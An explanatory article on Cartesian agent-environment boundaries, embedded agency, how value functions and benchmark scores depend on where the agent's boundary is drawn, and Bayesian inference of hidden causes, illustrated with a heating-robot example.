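# Cartesian boundaries in models of agents: observations in, actions out, and the agent that is part of its world

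## What a boundary between agent and world assumes

A Cartesian boundary is an assumed line between an agent and its environment, crossed only by observations coming in and actions going out. The agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a chess program, a robot's controller or a person. The environment is everything the model places outside the agent. Most theories of rational choice start from such a boundary, as does most of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The boundary lets a theorist specify what the agent can find out and what it can do, and then work out what it should do.

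The boundary between an agent and its world is an idealisation for any agent that physically exists. A robot's processor sits in the same room as the things its sensors measure, and heat, a power cut or a programmer can affect the processor without going through a sensor. The idealised model has no term for these influences. It often gives good answers anyway, because they are too weak or too rare to matter, but sometimes they matter a great deal.

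### The loop and its vocabulary

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, set the model out with very few assumptions. They begin with two finite sets, the actions and the observations, each with at least two members. An action is what crosses the boundary from the agent to the environment, and an observation is what crosses from the environment to the agent. The two sides take turns, so a run of the model is a sequence

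a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ a₃ o₃ …

and the sequence up to a given moment is the history, h. Abel and colleagues let the agent move first, but nothing hangs on that. A robot that checks a thermometer before it does anything has a history that begins with an observation.

Each side is then a function of the history. The agent's function is its policy, π(a | h), which gives the probability of each action after any history that ends in an observation. The environment's function, e(o | h), gives the probability of each observation after any history that ends in an action. The two functions form a loop in which the environment produces an observation, the agent takes an action drawn from its policy's probabilities, and the environment responds with the next observation. Each observation and action is added to the history as it occurs.

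A policy in this sense includes all learning from observations, because it is the complete rule for what to do after every possible history. Suppose a heating robot turns its heater on less often after several readings have shown the room too hot. Its policy has not changed, even though we would ordinarily say the robot has learned and changed its behavior, because "heat less after readings like these" was part of the policy from the start.

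The agent uses the whole history because the latest observation alone may leave out something that matters. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the easier case, where what the agent receives at each step contains everything about the past that bears on the future. In other cases, the environment has hidden causes, which are states that the agent does not observe but that affect what it observes. Earlier observations are evidence about these states, and an agent that discarded the history would lose that evidence.

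The definitions so far don't give the agent a goal. Abel and colleagues point out that their two definitions are symmetric, so swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. By these definitions alone, a room is as much an agent as the robot that heats it. To single out one side, the theorist adds something, usually a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of environments for AI agents built on language models, uses the same scheme with rewards included. It defines a history as the past observations, actions and rewards, a policy as a map from histories to probabilities of actions, and the best policy as the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The actions there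 are mostly text that the model writes, and the definitions apply to them unchanged.

### What may not cross

A Cartesian boundary assumes that an agent and its environment are connected by a loop of inputs and outputs and by nothing else. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, gives the example of a psychedelic mushroom. Eating one alters the processing that a person would use to interpret any data. In a Cartesian model, the environment can send the agent arbitrarily misleading observations, but it cannot destroy the agent (the stock example is an anvil dropped on its head) or alter how it computes.

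In the functions above, the environment determines the history that π takes as input but does not change π itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI this way. AIXI is Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs all computable environments. Its actions adapt to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

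The restriction also applies in the outward direction, where people overlook it more easily. The agent affects the environment only through its actions, so if two agents would act alike after every history, no environment can treat them differently, whatever goes on inside them. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) shows what can happen without this restriction. If the agent's code is inside the environment, and the environment can read it, then for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can then do as well as all its rivals in every environment, even in the long run. The environment in this proof is contrived, but people do read one another's intentions and programmers do read code, and they respond to what they find before any action has taken place.

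A leak is an influence between agent and environment that passes through neither observations nor actions. The mushroom is an inward leak and the code-reading environment an outward one. They need different fixes because an inward leak can impair the agent's reasoning, while an outward leak can lead it to mispredict the results of its choices.

The label "Cartesian" comes from René Descartes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Descartes*, he argued that a mind thinks and has no extension in space, while a body is extended and does not think, so either could exist without the other. His critics asked how two such different things could affect each other. Agent models borrow the picture of two separate things with a narrow connection between them, but not the metaphysics. The critics' question doesn't arise for these models because the theorist stipulates the connection.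 A thermostat can have a Cartesian boundary, and a person who thinks that minds are entirely physical can use the model without inconsistency. Orseau and Ring say only that the usual framework is reminiscent of dualism, and they grant that it has been quite successful as a working hypothesis.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call the same assumption "decoupled agency" and attribute it to the standard theory of reinforcement learning. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "Cartesian agency" for a different idea, a language model trained to predict text that engineers have connected to software that turns its outputs into actions. The boundary there is between two components of one AI system, not between an agent and its world.

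### Alexei and Emmy

The best-known account of what the boundary leaves out, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), contrasts two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei can hold in his head every game he might be playing, so he can be unsure only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself. Nothing in the game can affect his brain, and he can treat himself as an unchanging thing without parts.

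Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded, and they list four features of embedded agents.

- They have no well-defined input and output channels. Alexei can compare two buttons by working out what the game would do with each. Emmy's decision is itself one of the facts about her world, and she will make only one, so it is unclear what she is comparing when she asks whether another would have been better.
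- They are smaller than their environment. The standard way to reason under uncertainty, Bayesian reasoning, starts with a list of complete possible worlds and strikes out those that the observations contradict. Emmy cannot fit even one complete world into her head.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves. Emmy may change how she thinks, and then she needs some assurance that the change is for the better and leaves her goals intact.
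- They consist of the same sort of parts as the environment. The parts are open to the same physical influences as everything else, and a part that does some searching or planning of its own may end up working against the whole.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four as separate. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts. A world much larger than she is may contain copies of her. If it does, it is unclear where her output channel is, because her copies are making the same decision in other places.

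The first feature, the most abstract of the four, has a precise counterpart in recent mathematics. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of model of an interaction. The first predicts future observations given any future actions, the second predicts future actions given any future observations, and the third predicts the stream of actions and observations that the agent and environment produce together. Alexei has a model of the first kind, a function he can try inputs on. A model of the third kind has no free input and describes what will happen with this agent in place. Baltieri and colleagues explicitly connect it with embedded agency.

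In their example, the environment holds a hidden coin. The agent can toss the coin again or leave it as it lies, and after either action it gets a somewhat unreliable reading of which side is up. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions has to include leaving the coin alone a hundred times in a row. Each further reading shifts the probability of heads, so the model needs infinitely many distinct states. If a simple controller chooses the actions, and always tosses the coin again after leaving it alone once or twice, the model needs only finitely many states because the long runs never occur. This smaller model is enough to predict what happens under that controller. However, it can't predict which readings would have been likely if the controller had left the coin alone a third time in a row, and an agent needs such predictions to compare actions.

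Alexei's advantages do not all come from his boundary. He is also larger than his environment, which is an extra assumption, and Demski and Garrabrant say only that the separation partly accounts for his advantages. A chess program on a server receives and sends moves through clean input and output channels, but it cannot hold every possible game in memory. An agent can therefore have some of Emmy's troubles even when its boundary holds perfectly.

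### A robot that keeps a room warm

For example, a robot has the job of keeping one room warm. The room has a window that is open with probability 0.2, but the robot cannot see it. The robot gets a thermometer reading of either "cold" or "not cold". This is an unreliable sign of whether the window is open, because the thermometer reads "cold" fairly often even when the window is closed. After the reading, the robot picks one of three actions, and the room then either becomes warm or does not. The robot scores 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one, minus a penalty for the action.

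| | Window closed | Window open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this state | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Thermometer reads "cold" | 0.3 | 0.9 | – |
| Room becomes warm after "do nothing" | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Room becomes warm after "heat" | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Room becomes warm after "shut the window and heat" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 |

The agent's side of the boundary contains only the policy and whatever computing the robot does to arrive at it. When the robot acts, its history is a single reading, so a policy only has to specify one action for "cold" and one for "not cold". With three actions available for each reading, there are nine policies, not counting those that choose at random.

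Everything else belongs to the environment, including the window, which is the hidden cause, and the temperature of the room. The thermometer and the heater belong to it too, even if both are bolted to the robot's body. Sutton and Barto generally count a robot's sensors and motors as part of the environment, because they place whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside the agent. The robot can decide to heat, but it cannot decide that the heater will work. Only the thermometer's reading crosses the boundary into the agent, and only the agent's choice of action crosses out. The robot also cannot control how much a warm room is worth or what the costs are. These define its task, and it would have no task if it could set them as it pleased.

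This robot is an Alexei by construction, because it knows every number in the table and is uncertain only about which of two hidden states its world is in. The Cartesian assumption adds two things that the table does not show. First, an open window can make the room cold and the reading "cold", but it cannot chill the robot's processor so much that the robot skips steps in its reasoning. Second, the window is open with probability 0.2 whatever policy the robot follows. That figure would be wrong, even before the robot had acted, if a caretaker read the robot's program, saw that it always shuts the window, and stopped closing the window themselves.

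## Choosing where to draw the boundary

The heating robot carries its own thermometer, but the model above counts the thermometer as part of the environment. The numbers in the table are also compatible with putting the thermometer inside the agent, in which case the input crossing the boundary would be whatever the thermometer responds to. Although the physical robot stays the same, moving the boundary changes some of the quantities that theorists compute for an agent, including its best possible score.

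### One game screen and two value functions

Reinforcement learning researchers often train neural networks to play video games from the pixels on the screen. The full screen has more pixels than the network needs, so a preprocessing step shrinks the image first. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that this step can be treated as part of the environment, in which case the agent observes small images, or as part of the agent, which then observes full-size images and shrinks them itself.

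The network's task is to learn the optimal value function, Q*(s, a), which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The state s is whatever the agent receives across the boundary, so each boundary has its own Q*, and the task is ambiguous until the boundary is specified. Suppose two full-size screens differ only by a bullet one pixel wide, which disappears when the image shrinks. Q* can assign the two screens different values if the boundary is before the shrinking step, but if it is after, the agent receives the same small image for both, and their values are the same unless earlier images tell them apart.

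The same thing happens to the heating robot. In the table, the thermometer's reading depends only on the window. If the thermometer is part of the agent, what comes in from outside is the state of the window itself. The best action is then to heat when the window is closed, for a value of 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, and to shut the window and heat when it is open, for 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. Because the window is open with probability 0.2, the optimal value for this boundary is

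0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.83.

The real robot can't reach 0.83, because its program receives only the thermometer reading and has to respond to "cold" in the same way whether the window is open or closed. 0.83 is the optimum over all rules that link window states to actions, including rules the robot can't follow with an unreliable thermometer. By contrast, a program that always heats averages 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76 wherever the modeller draws the boundary.

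Jiang divides the standard quantities of reinforcement learning in the same way. The optimal value function, optimal policy and optimal expected reward all depend on the boundary. The expected reward of a fixed policy from the usual starting conditions does not, because it can be estimated without specifying the boundary, by running the policy many times and averaging the results.

In an extreme case, which Jiang calls "boundary 0", the observation includes everything in the computer that runs the game, even the state of its random number generator. Nothing is then random to the agent, and the optimal policy is that of a player who knows every number the generator will produce. Some training methods come close to this by accident. They restore a saved copy of the computer's memory, search for the best moves from that point, and use the results as demonstrations for a network that sees only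 the screen.

Jiang constructs a case in which such demonstrations are useless. A player's early moves determine the probability, between 0.5 and 1, of a final reward of 1. Jiang then replaces this random reward with a random jump to one of two states, each with a different winning action. An expert who can tell the states apart always wins, whatever it did earlier, so its early moves may be arbitrary. A learner that can't tell them apart still needs good early moves, but it can't learn them by copying the expert.

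### One problem with guarantees of 0.5 and −0.5

Jiang worries mainly about theorems that guarantee how well a learning algorithm will do. He shows the problem in its simplest form with a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem in which the agent sees a context, takes an action and gets a reward.

The first version has two contexts, A and B, each with probability 0.5. Only one action is available, and it gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner tries to predict the reward, but its only candidate function predicts 0.5 in both contexts. The second version has a single context, and the only action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The learner's only candidate again predicts 0.5. The two versions are the same problem for the learner because its function does not distinguish A from B. They differ only in whether the step that loses the distinction belongs to the agent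 or to the environment.

A standard type of theorem guarantees that the learned policy's expected reward is at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

Here v* is the optimal expected reward, and ε is the error that comes from having limited data or fitting them imperfectly. C measures how thinly the data cover some of the actions, and equals 1 when there is only one action. The last term, ε_approx, is the average squared gap between Q* and the candidate function closest to it. Take ε to be 0. In the version with one context, the expected reward is 0.5 and the candidate predicts exactly that, so ε_approx is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. In the version with two contexts, the true values are 1 and 0. The candidate misses each by 0.5, so ε_approx is 0.25 and the guarantee is

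0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5.

The second guarantee is empty because the reward can never fall below 0. The actual expected reward is 0.5 in both versions. With only one action, the agent cannot choose wrongly, and Jiang says the example is meant only to expose the inconsistency. He adds that a more refined theorem of the same type would not help, because any guarantee that subtracts something for the gap between Q* and the candidates must be below 0.5 for the version with two contexts.

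The algorithm behaves identically in both versions. It picks the candidate function with the smallest average squared difference between predicted and received rewards. As long as the set of candidates stays fixed, each candidate's prediction for each recorded reward is the same wherever the modeller draws the boundary, so the algorithm ends up with the same function and the same policy. If an engineer removed the shrinking step and gave the network the full screen, that would be a different system, and its behavior could change.

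Jiang's repair is to rewrite the theorem's assumptions so that they never mention individual contexts. They may refer only to the candidate functions' outputs, averaged over data that the system would naturally produce. The usual assumption is that Q* is among the candidates. Jiang instead asks for a candidate f* that meets two conditions:

- For every policy that the learner could end up with, f*'s average prediction equals the average reward.
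- On the training data, any other candidate's squared error exceeds that of f* by exactly the average squared distance between the two.

The new theorem guarantees at least the expected reward of f*'s policy minus 2√(Cε). In the example, the constant prediction of 0.5 matches the average reward and there is no competing prediction, so the theorem guarantees 0.5 under either boundary.

Jiang shows why the condition on squared errors is necessary. Suppose both contexts yield exactly 0.5, and one candidate predicts 1 and 0 while another predicts 0.6 in both. The first has the right average, but its squared error is 0.25 and the second's is 0.01, so the algorithm picks the second, whose average is wrong.

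He then extends the repair to problems with many steps, where the proof is harder. The new assumptions also have the advantage of being testable with data, at least in principle, although checking every candidate and every policy would take a great deal of work. By contrast, no finite amount of data is always enough to establish whether Q* is among the candidates, because a learner may never see the same state twice. Jiang doesn't want theorists to abandon analyses that depend on the boundary, which have simpler mathematics. But his results rule out calling a system "nearly optimal" without saying for which boundary.

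### Whether agency depends on a frame

Jiang assumes there is an agent and asks where it ends. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent at all also depends on choices an observer makes. They build on a definition of agency from *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and split it into four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues say that an observer has to make a commitment for each condition before there is an answer to whether the system meets it. They call the four commitments together a reference frame.

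Jiang's work already covers the commitment to a boundary. Abel and colleagues add the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Someone who uses the stick to feel their way through a dark room senses the floor at its tip, so it is natural to count the stick as part of the agent. If the same person examines the stick for cracks, it belongs to the environment. One could also draw a thermostat's boundary in several places, for example by including its temperature sensor or leaving it out.

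Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer uses to describe causes and effects. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall does not seem to be doing anything itself. But if the description left out the ball and its operator, the only remaining source for the wall's fall would be the wall.

Goals are harder to identify, because any behavior fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does. An observer needs some further principle to call a goal meaningful.

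Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat switches the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one, so its output changes with its input, but it follows one fixed rule. Similarly, the heating robot can learn from its readings while its policy stays the same.

Abel and colleagues describe the argument as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to future work. They also call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which can mean either that an observer has to choose a frame before the question has an answer, or that no choice is better than any other. The four arguments support only the first claim. The speed of a train is relative in the same way. It is zero relative to a seated passenger and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform, but someone can still be wrong about either figure, and a person standing on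 the platform has an obvious reason to care about the second.

The broken thermostat shows how a purpose narrows the options. Suppose someone opens a window and wants to predict what the heating will do. Saying that the working thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees correctly predicts that the heater will run for longer. Saying the same of the broken one gives a wrong prediction if its dial is stuck and it doesn't respond to the room. For this purpose, it is useful to describe only the working thermostat as having a goal. Abel and colleagues mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should treat a system as an agent when it is useful to do so, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be a rule for selecting frames. But they think it is unclear which rules of this kind are defensible.

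Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition started the argument, reject boundaries that depend on an observer. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. If an agent's boundary were like this, another agent would have to draw it, and that agent's boundary would need a third, and so on without end. They conclude that a genuine agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, as living cells do by maintaining themselves. *A Matter of Time* (2026) takes a similar view of mathematical boundaries such as Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that statistically separate two parts of a system. It argues that these boundaries become meaningful only after a living organisation has set itself apart.

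This objection is a good one against a theory of what agency ultimately is, because if agency is relative to a purpose, something that has purposes must already exist. It has much less force against a modeller who wants to predict a robot, since the modeller's existence isn't in question. Self-maintenance also leaves many practical choices open. A person maintains their body and not their stick, but a model that puts the stick inside the boundary may better predict how they cross a dark room. By Barandiaran and colleagues' standard, most robots are agents only because their designers find the description useful, but models with a Cartesian boundary still work for these robots. For modelling, the boundary depends on the purpose, and once someone has chosen the purpose, some boundaries are plainly worse than others.

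### The line inside a language-model agent

AI agents built on language models have an obvious candidate for the boundary, because engineers assemble them from separate pieces. The model takes in text and produces text. Another program, often called a harness or runtime, composes the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests, and adds the results to its next input. This loop repeats until the runtime stops it. In *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, Tim Sainburg and Caleb Weinreb call the interface between the learned model and this engineered program the "Cartesian cut". A modeller may decide to put the Cartesian boundary at this cut, though the cut is not itself a Cartesian boundary.

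The runtime determines which tools exist, when to retry after an error, when to stop and which memories survive. The model can take these into account only if the runtime writes them into its input. Sainburg and Weinreb stress that the cut concerns how the system runs, not how the model was trained, so a model trained by trial and error can use the same interface as one trained only to predict text.

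Writers on language-model agents draw the agent's boundary in different places without much comment. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a model acts only on what is in its limited input window. This fits a narrow boundary, where the model is the agent, the input window is its observation channel, and stored files and tools are part of the environment. *Agentic Software* (2026) draws a wider boundary, defining an agent as a language model together with its tools, memory and planning mechanism. The agent's observation is then a user's request, and its actions are whatever the tools do to the world.

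According to Sainburg and Weinreb, the split lets developers start from a model that has already learned many human skills from text, including how people break down tasks and correct mistakes. Developers can then attach tools that do specific jobs reliably, such as running code. Because every request passes through the interface as text, they can also log, block or rate-limit requests without retraining the model.

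The drawback is that everything has to pass through the interface. In a brain, the systems that choose actions have continuous access to signals about confidence, arousal and movement errors. In a language-model agent, a designer has to know that such a variable matters and find a way to express it as text. Small changes in input format can also change behavior a great deal, so a poor runtime can make a model seem less capable than it is. The text that crosses the interface can also look more informative than it is, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind its choice.

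Sainburg and Weinreb see two ways to move away from this design. Developers can keep the model as an adviser and leave the acting to people, or they can train a single system to handle its own memory, stopping and error recovery. An adviser can still influence events by persuading people, and the single system is harder to inspect. Sainburg and Weinreb expect a drift towards the second design, because training on the outcomes of tool use moves decisions from the runtime into the model.

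### Two scores for one model

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* reports no experiments, but a benchmark result from later the same year illustrates its point about runtimes. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

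The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the full results are more informative:

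| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had found a smaller effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it retained its reasoning and compacted its history. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores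 use one standardized approach so that comparisons between models are fair.

These results show that "GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" is an incomplete description, but they don't determine where the agent ends, because two ways of drawing the boundary fit every number in the table. If the boundary contains only the model, one agent is acting in two environments, and one environment returns more of the agent's earlier thinking. If the boundary also contains the harness, two agents are playing the same games, and one has a better memory.

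The scores can show the effect of changing one part while the rest stays the same. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%, and this difference is due to the models. Changing only the harness raises Astra's score by about 36 percentage points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. The harness therefore doesn't add a fixed amount that one could subtract to find the model's own ability.

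A wide boundary can also credit an agent with somebody else's skill. A copy of a community leaderboard, ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, includes a "Human Intelligence Harness" with a self-reported 95.3% on the public games. According to its description, people built as much human intelligence into the harness as they could. The Provider Adapter is different because most of what it preserves is the model's own reasoning. In a third setup, which falls in between, Astra was given a place to run code and wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who tried the games had no such tools. But the model made the tools, so someone who wants to know what it can achieve on its own initiative has a reason to count them as its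 work.

### What to settle before drawing the line

The choice of boundary depends first on what the model of the agent has to predict. A company that wants to know what a coding assistant will do to its files should draw the boundary around both the language model and the runtime, because they will act on the files together. A developer deciding which language model to put in the assistant should draw it around the language model alone and hold the runtime fixed. For the heating robot, a tenant who only wants to know how often the room will be warm could treat the whole machine as the agent. An engineer writing the robot's program has to draw the boundary at the thermometer's reading, or they will aim for the 0.83 that the program can't achieve.

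The boundary also depends on what the agent controls. Sutton and Barto's rule puts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* adds that this holds even for things the agent understands completely. A language model can output a command to delete a file, but the runtime can block it, so a model of the language model's choices should put the permission check outside the boundary. By this test, the definition in *Agentic Software* is too wide when it includes a database that other people can edit. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment.

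Finally, the agent's side of the boundary has to stay fixed while the model is in use. Suppose an assistant keeps a memory file, and another program edits the file overnight. If the file is inside the agent, the edit is a leak, because it changes how the agent responds without passing through an observation. If the file is outside, the agent reads something different the next morning, and the model can handle that. Similarly, if someone holds a lighter under a robot's thermometer, the model can handle the false reading as long as the thermometer is outside the agent. Moving a part outside makes the environment more complicated to describe, but it makes leaks less likely.

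The boundary can only be moved inward so far, because some physical thing has to do the agent's computing, and heat or a programmer can alter that thing. A boundary that works for one version of a system may also fail for the next, for instance if retraining moves the decision about when to stop from the runtime into the model. When two purposes call for different boundaries, the modeller can use two models. A part that is the agent in one model can be environment in another. Sutton and Barto note that many agents may be operating inside one complicated robot. This all assumes that someone knows the system's parts and what they are for. Where nobody does, researchers have tried to find boundaries from patterns of independence among its physical parts.

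## Inferring hidden causes from observations

The heating robot's best action depends on the state of the window, but the robot receives only the thermometer's reading. The window affects the reading, so the robot has to reason backward from the reading to the state of the window.

### From effect to cause

Most chains of causes are longer than this. When someone reads a news article on a screen, light reaches their eyes and their brain forms an image from it. They recognise the shapes in the image as words, and the words as an article. Then they can ask who wrote it, which events the writer was describing, and what caused those events. At each step, the reader treats what they have just inferred as an effect and looks for its cause.

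An idealised agent with unlimited computing power could do this for everything it observes. On its input side, such an agent would be a causal mirror, because its observations would give it an image of the past that produced them. (On its output side, it would plan backwards from a goal to its own actions.)

Bayes' rule gives the size of each backward step. The simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* is

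P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

H is a hypothesis, such as "the window is open", and E is the evidence, such as a reading of "cold". The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and the posterior, P(H | E), is its probability afterwards. The rule is useful because people often know P(E | H), the probability of an effect given its cause. For example, an engineer can open the window and count how often the thermometer reads "cold".

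The overall probability of a "cold" reading is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, so

P(open | cold) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.42 = 3/7, or about 0.43.

The same calculation works with counts. In 1,000 typical hours, the window is open for 200, and 180 of those have a "cold" reading. It is closed for the other 800, and 240 of those have a "cold" reading. A "cold" reading rules out the 580 hours without one, which leaves 420, and the window is open in 180 of them.

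A "not cold" reading lowers the probability that the window is open to 0.02 / 0.58, or about 0.03. It is stronger evidence than a "cold" reading because it is seven times as likely with the window closed as with it open (0.7 against 0.1), while "cold" is only three times as likely with the window open as with it closed.

The posterior also depends on the prior. If the window were open half the time, a "cold" reading would raise the probability to 0.75. The robot gets its prior from the table, but Bayesians disagree about where priors should come from. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

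The robot can go back another step, to the cause of the cause. Suppose a tenant is at home with probability 0.4 and opens the window half the time when at home, and the window is always closed when the tenant is out. The window is then open with probability 0.2, as before. If it is open, the tenant must be at home. If it is closed, the tenant is at home with probability 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. After a "cold" reading, the probability that the tenant is at home is therefore

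3/7 × 1 + 4/7 × 0.25 = 4/7, or about 0.57.

### Predict, then correct

So far, the robot has used one reading of a window that stays as it is. In a changing world, the agent has to update repeatedly, and it can do so without going through its whole history each time. Let bₜ(s) be the probability that the agent gives to hidden state s after its t-th observation. The update is

bₜ(s′) ∝ P(oₜ | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ₋₁(s).

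The sum on the right is the prediction. For each state the world may have been in, the agent works out which states are likely now, given the action aₜ. The factor P(oₜ | s′) is the correction, which favours states that make the new observation likely. The sign ∝ means that the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1. Engineers call this procedure a Bayes filter.

Suppose that, in any hour, a closed window opens with probability 0.1 and an open one closes with probability 0.4. In the long run, it is open 20% of the time, which matches the table. After a first "cold" reading, the robot leaves the window alone for an hour. Its prediction is

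3/7 × 0.6 + 4/7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.31.

A second "cold" reading corrects this to about 0.58, and a "not cold" reading would correct it to about 0.06. If the robot had no further readings, its probability would drift back towards 0.2, because old evidence becomes less informative about the present. If the robot had shut the window, the prediction would have started from a closed window, which is why the formula includes the action. The second "cold" reading is also evidence about the past, and raises the probability that the window was open an hour earlier from 0.43 to 0.58.

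The filter gives correct probabilities only if the hidden state includes everything in the past that matters for the future, and if each reading depends only on the current state. A thermometer jammed on "cold" breaks the second condition. With these numbers, an endless run of "cold" readings pushes the probability of an open window up to about 0.72, even though a jammed thermometer provides no information about the window. The robot can handle this if its hidden states include whether the thermometer works, because a long run of "cold" readings then also counts as evidence of a fault. Each variable added in this way gives the robot more combinations of states to track.

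### Why inversion is hard

Reasoning from effects to causes is hard for two separate reasons. The first is that different causes can produce the same observation. Four in seven of the robot's "cold" readings occur with the window closed, so the probability that the window is open given a "cold" reading is 3/7. More computation can't improve that answer, because it is already correct given the evidence. The robot would need another sensor or another reading.

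The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. To find P(E), an agent has to add up the probability of the evidence over every combination of hidden causes, and 30 yes-or-no causes have more than a billion combinations. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022) note in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* that exact inference is often infeasible for this reason, but that the agent can use approximations if it can calculate the joint probability of the evidence and any one combination. In importance sampling, for example, the agent draws a manageable number of combinations at random and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence better.

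An embedded agent is also smaller than its world, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, so it can only be an approximate causal mirror.

An agent that can't do every calculation at once can also learn something without observing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Einstein in 1915. Astronomers had known for at least fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory did not predict. Einstein worked out that his new theory implied the shift, and rightly became more confident in the theory, although no new data had crossed the boundary between him and his environment. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't represent this, because it treats the agent as already knowing every logical consequence of its hypotheses. A standard reply is that Einstein learned a new fact, that the theory implies the shift. But he must then have been uncertain about a matter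 of logic, which the usual laws of probability don't allow.

### What shortcuts keep and lose

In practice, agents rarely reason through every link in the chain between a hidden cause and an observation. An experienced reader forms a view of what happened directly from an article, without thinking about witnesses, reporters and editors. The reader's trust in the article may still reflect how those people work, because it comes from long experience of what they produce.

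In the heating robot example, the numbers above imply that the thermometer reads "cold" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 when the tenant is at home, and 0.3 when the tenant is out. A robot that had learned only these two figures about the thermometer could infer directly from a "cold" reading that the tenant is at home with probability 4/7. It would not represent the window, even though the 0.6 is an average over the window's two states.

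The shortcut fails if an intermediate cause changes. Suppose winter comes and the tenant, when at home, now opens the window only a tenth of the time. The correct probability after "cold" falls to about 0.44, but the shortcut still gives 0.57. A robot that represents the window can change one number and keep everything it knows about the thermometer, while a robot with only the shortcut has to learn a replacement for the 0.6 from new data. Similarly, a reader's trust in a newspaper may be out of date if a new owner has dismissed the fact-checkers.

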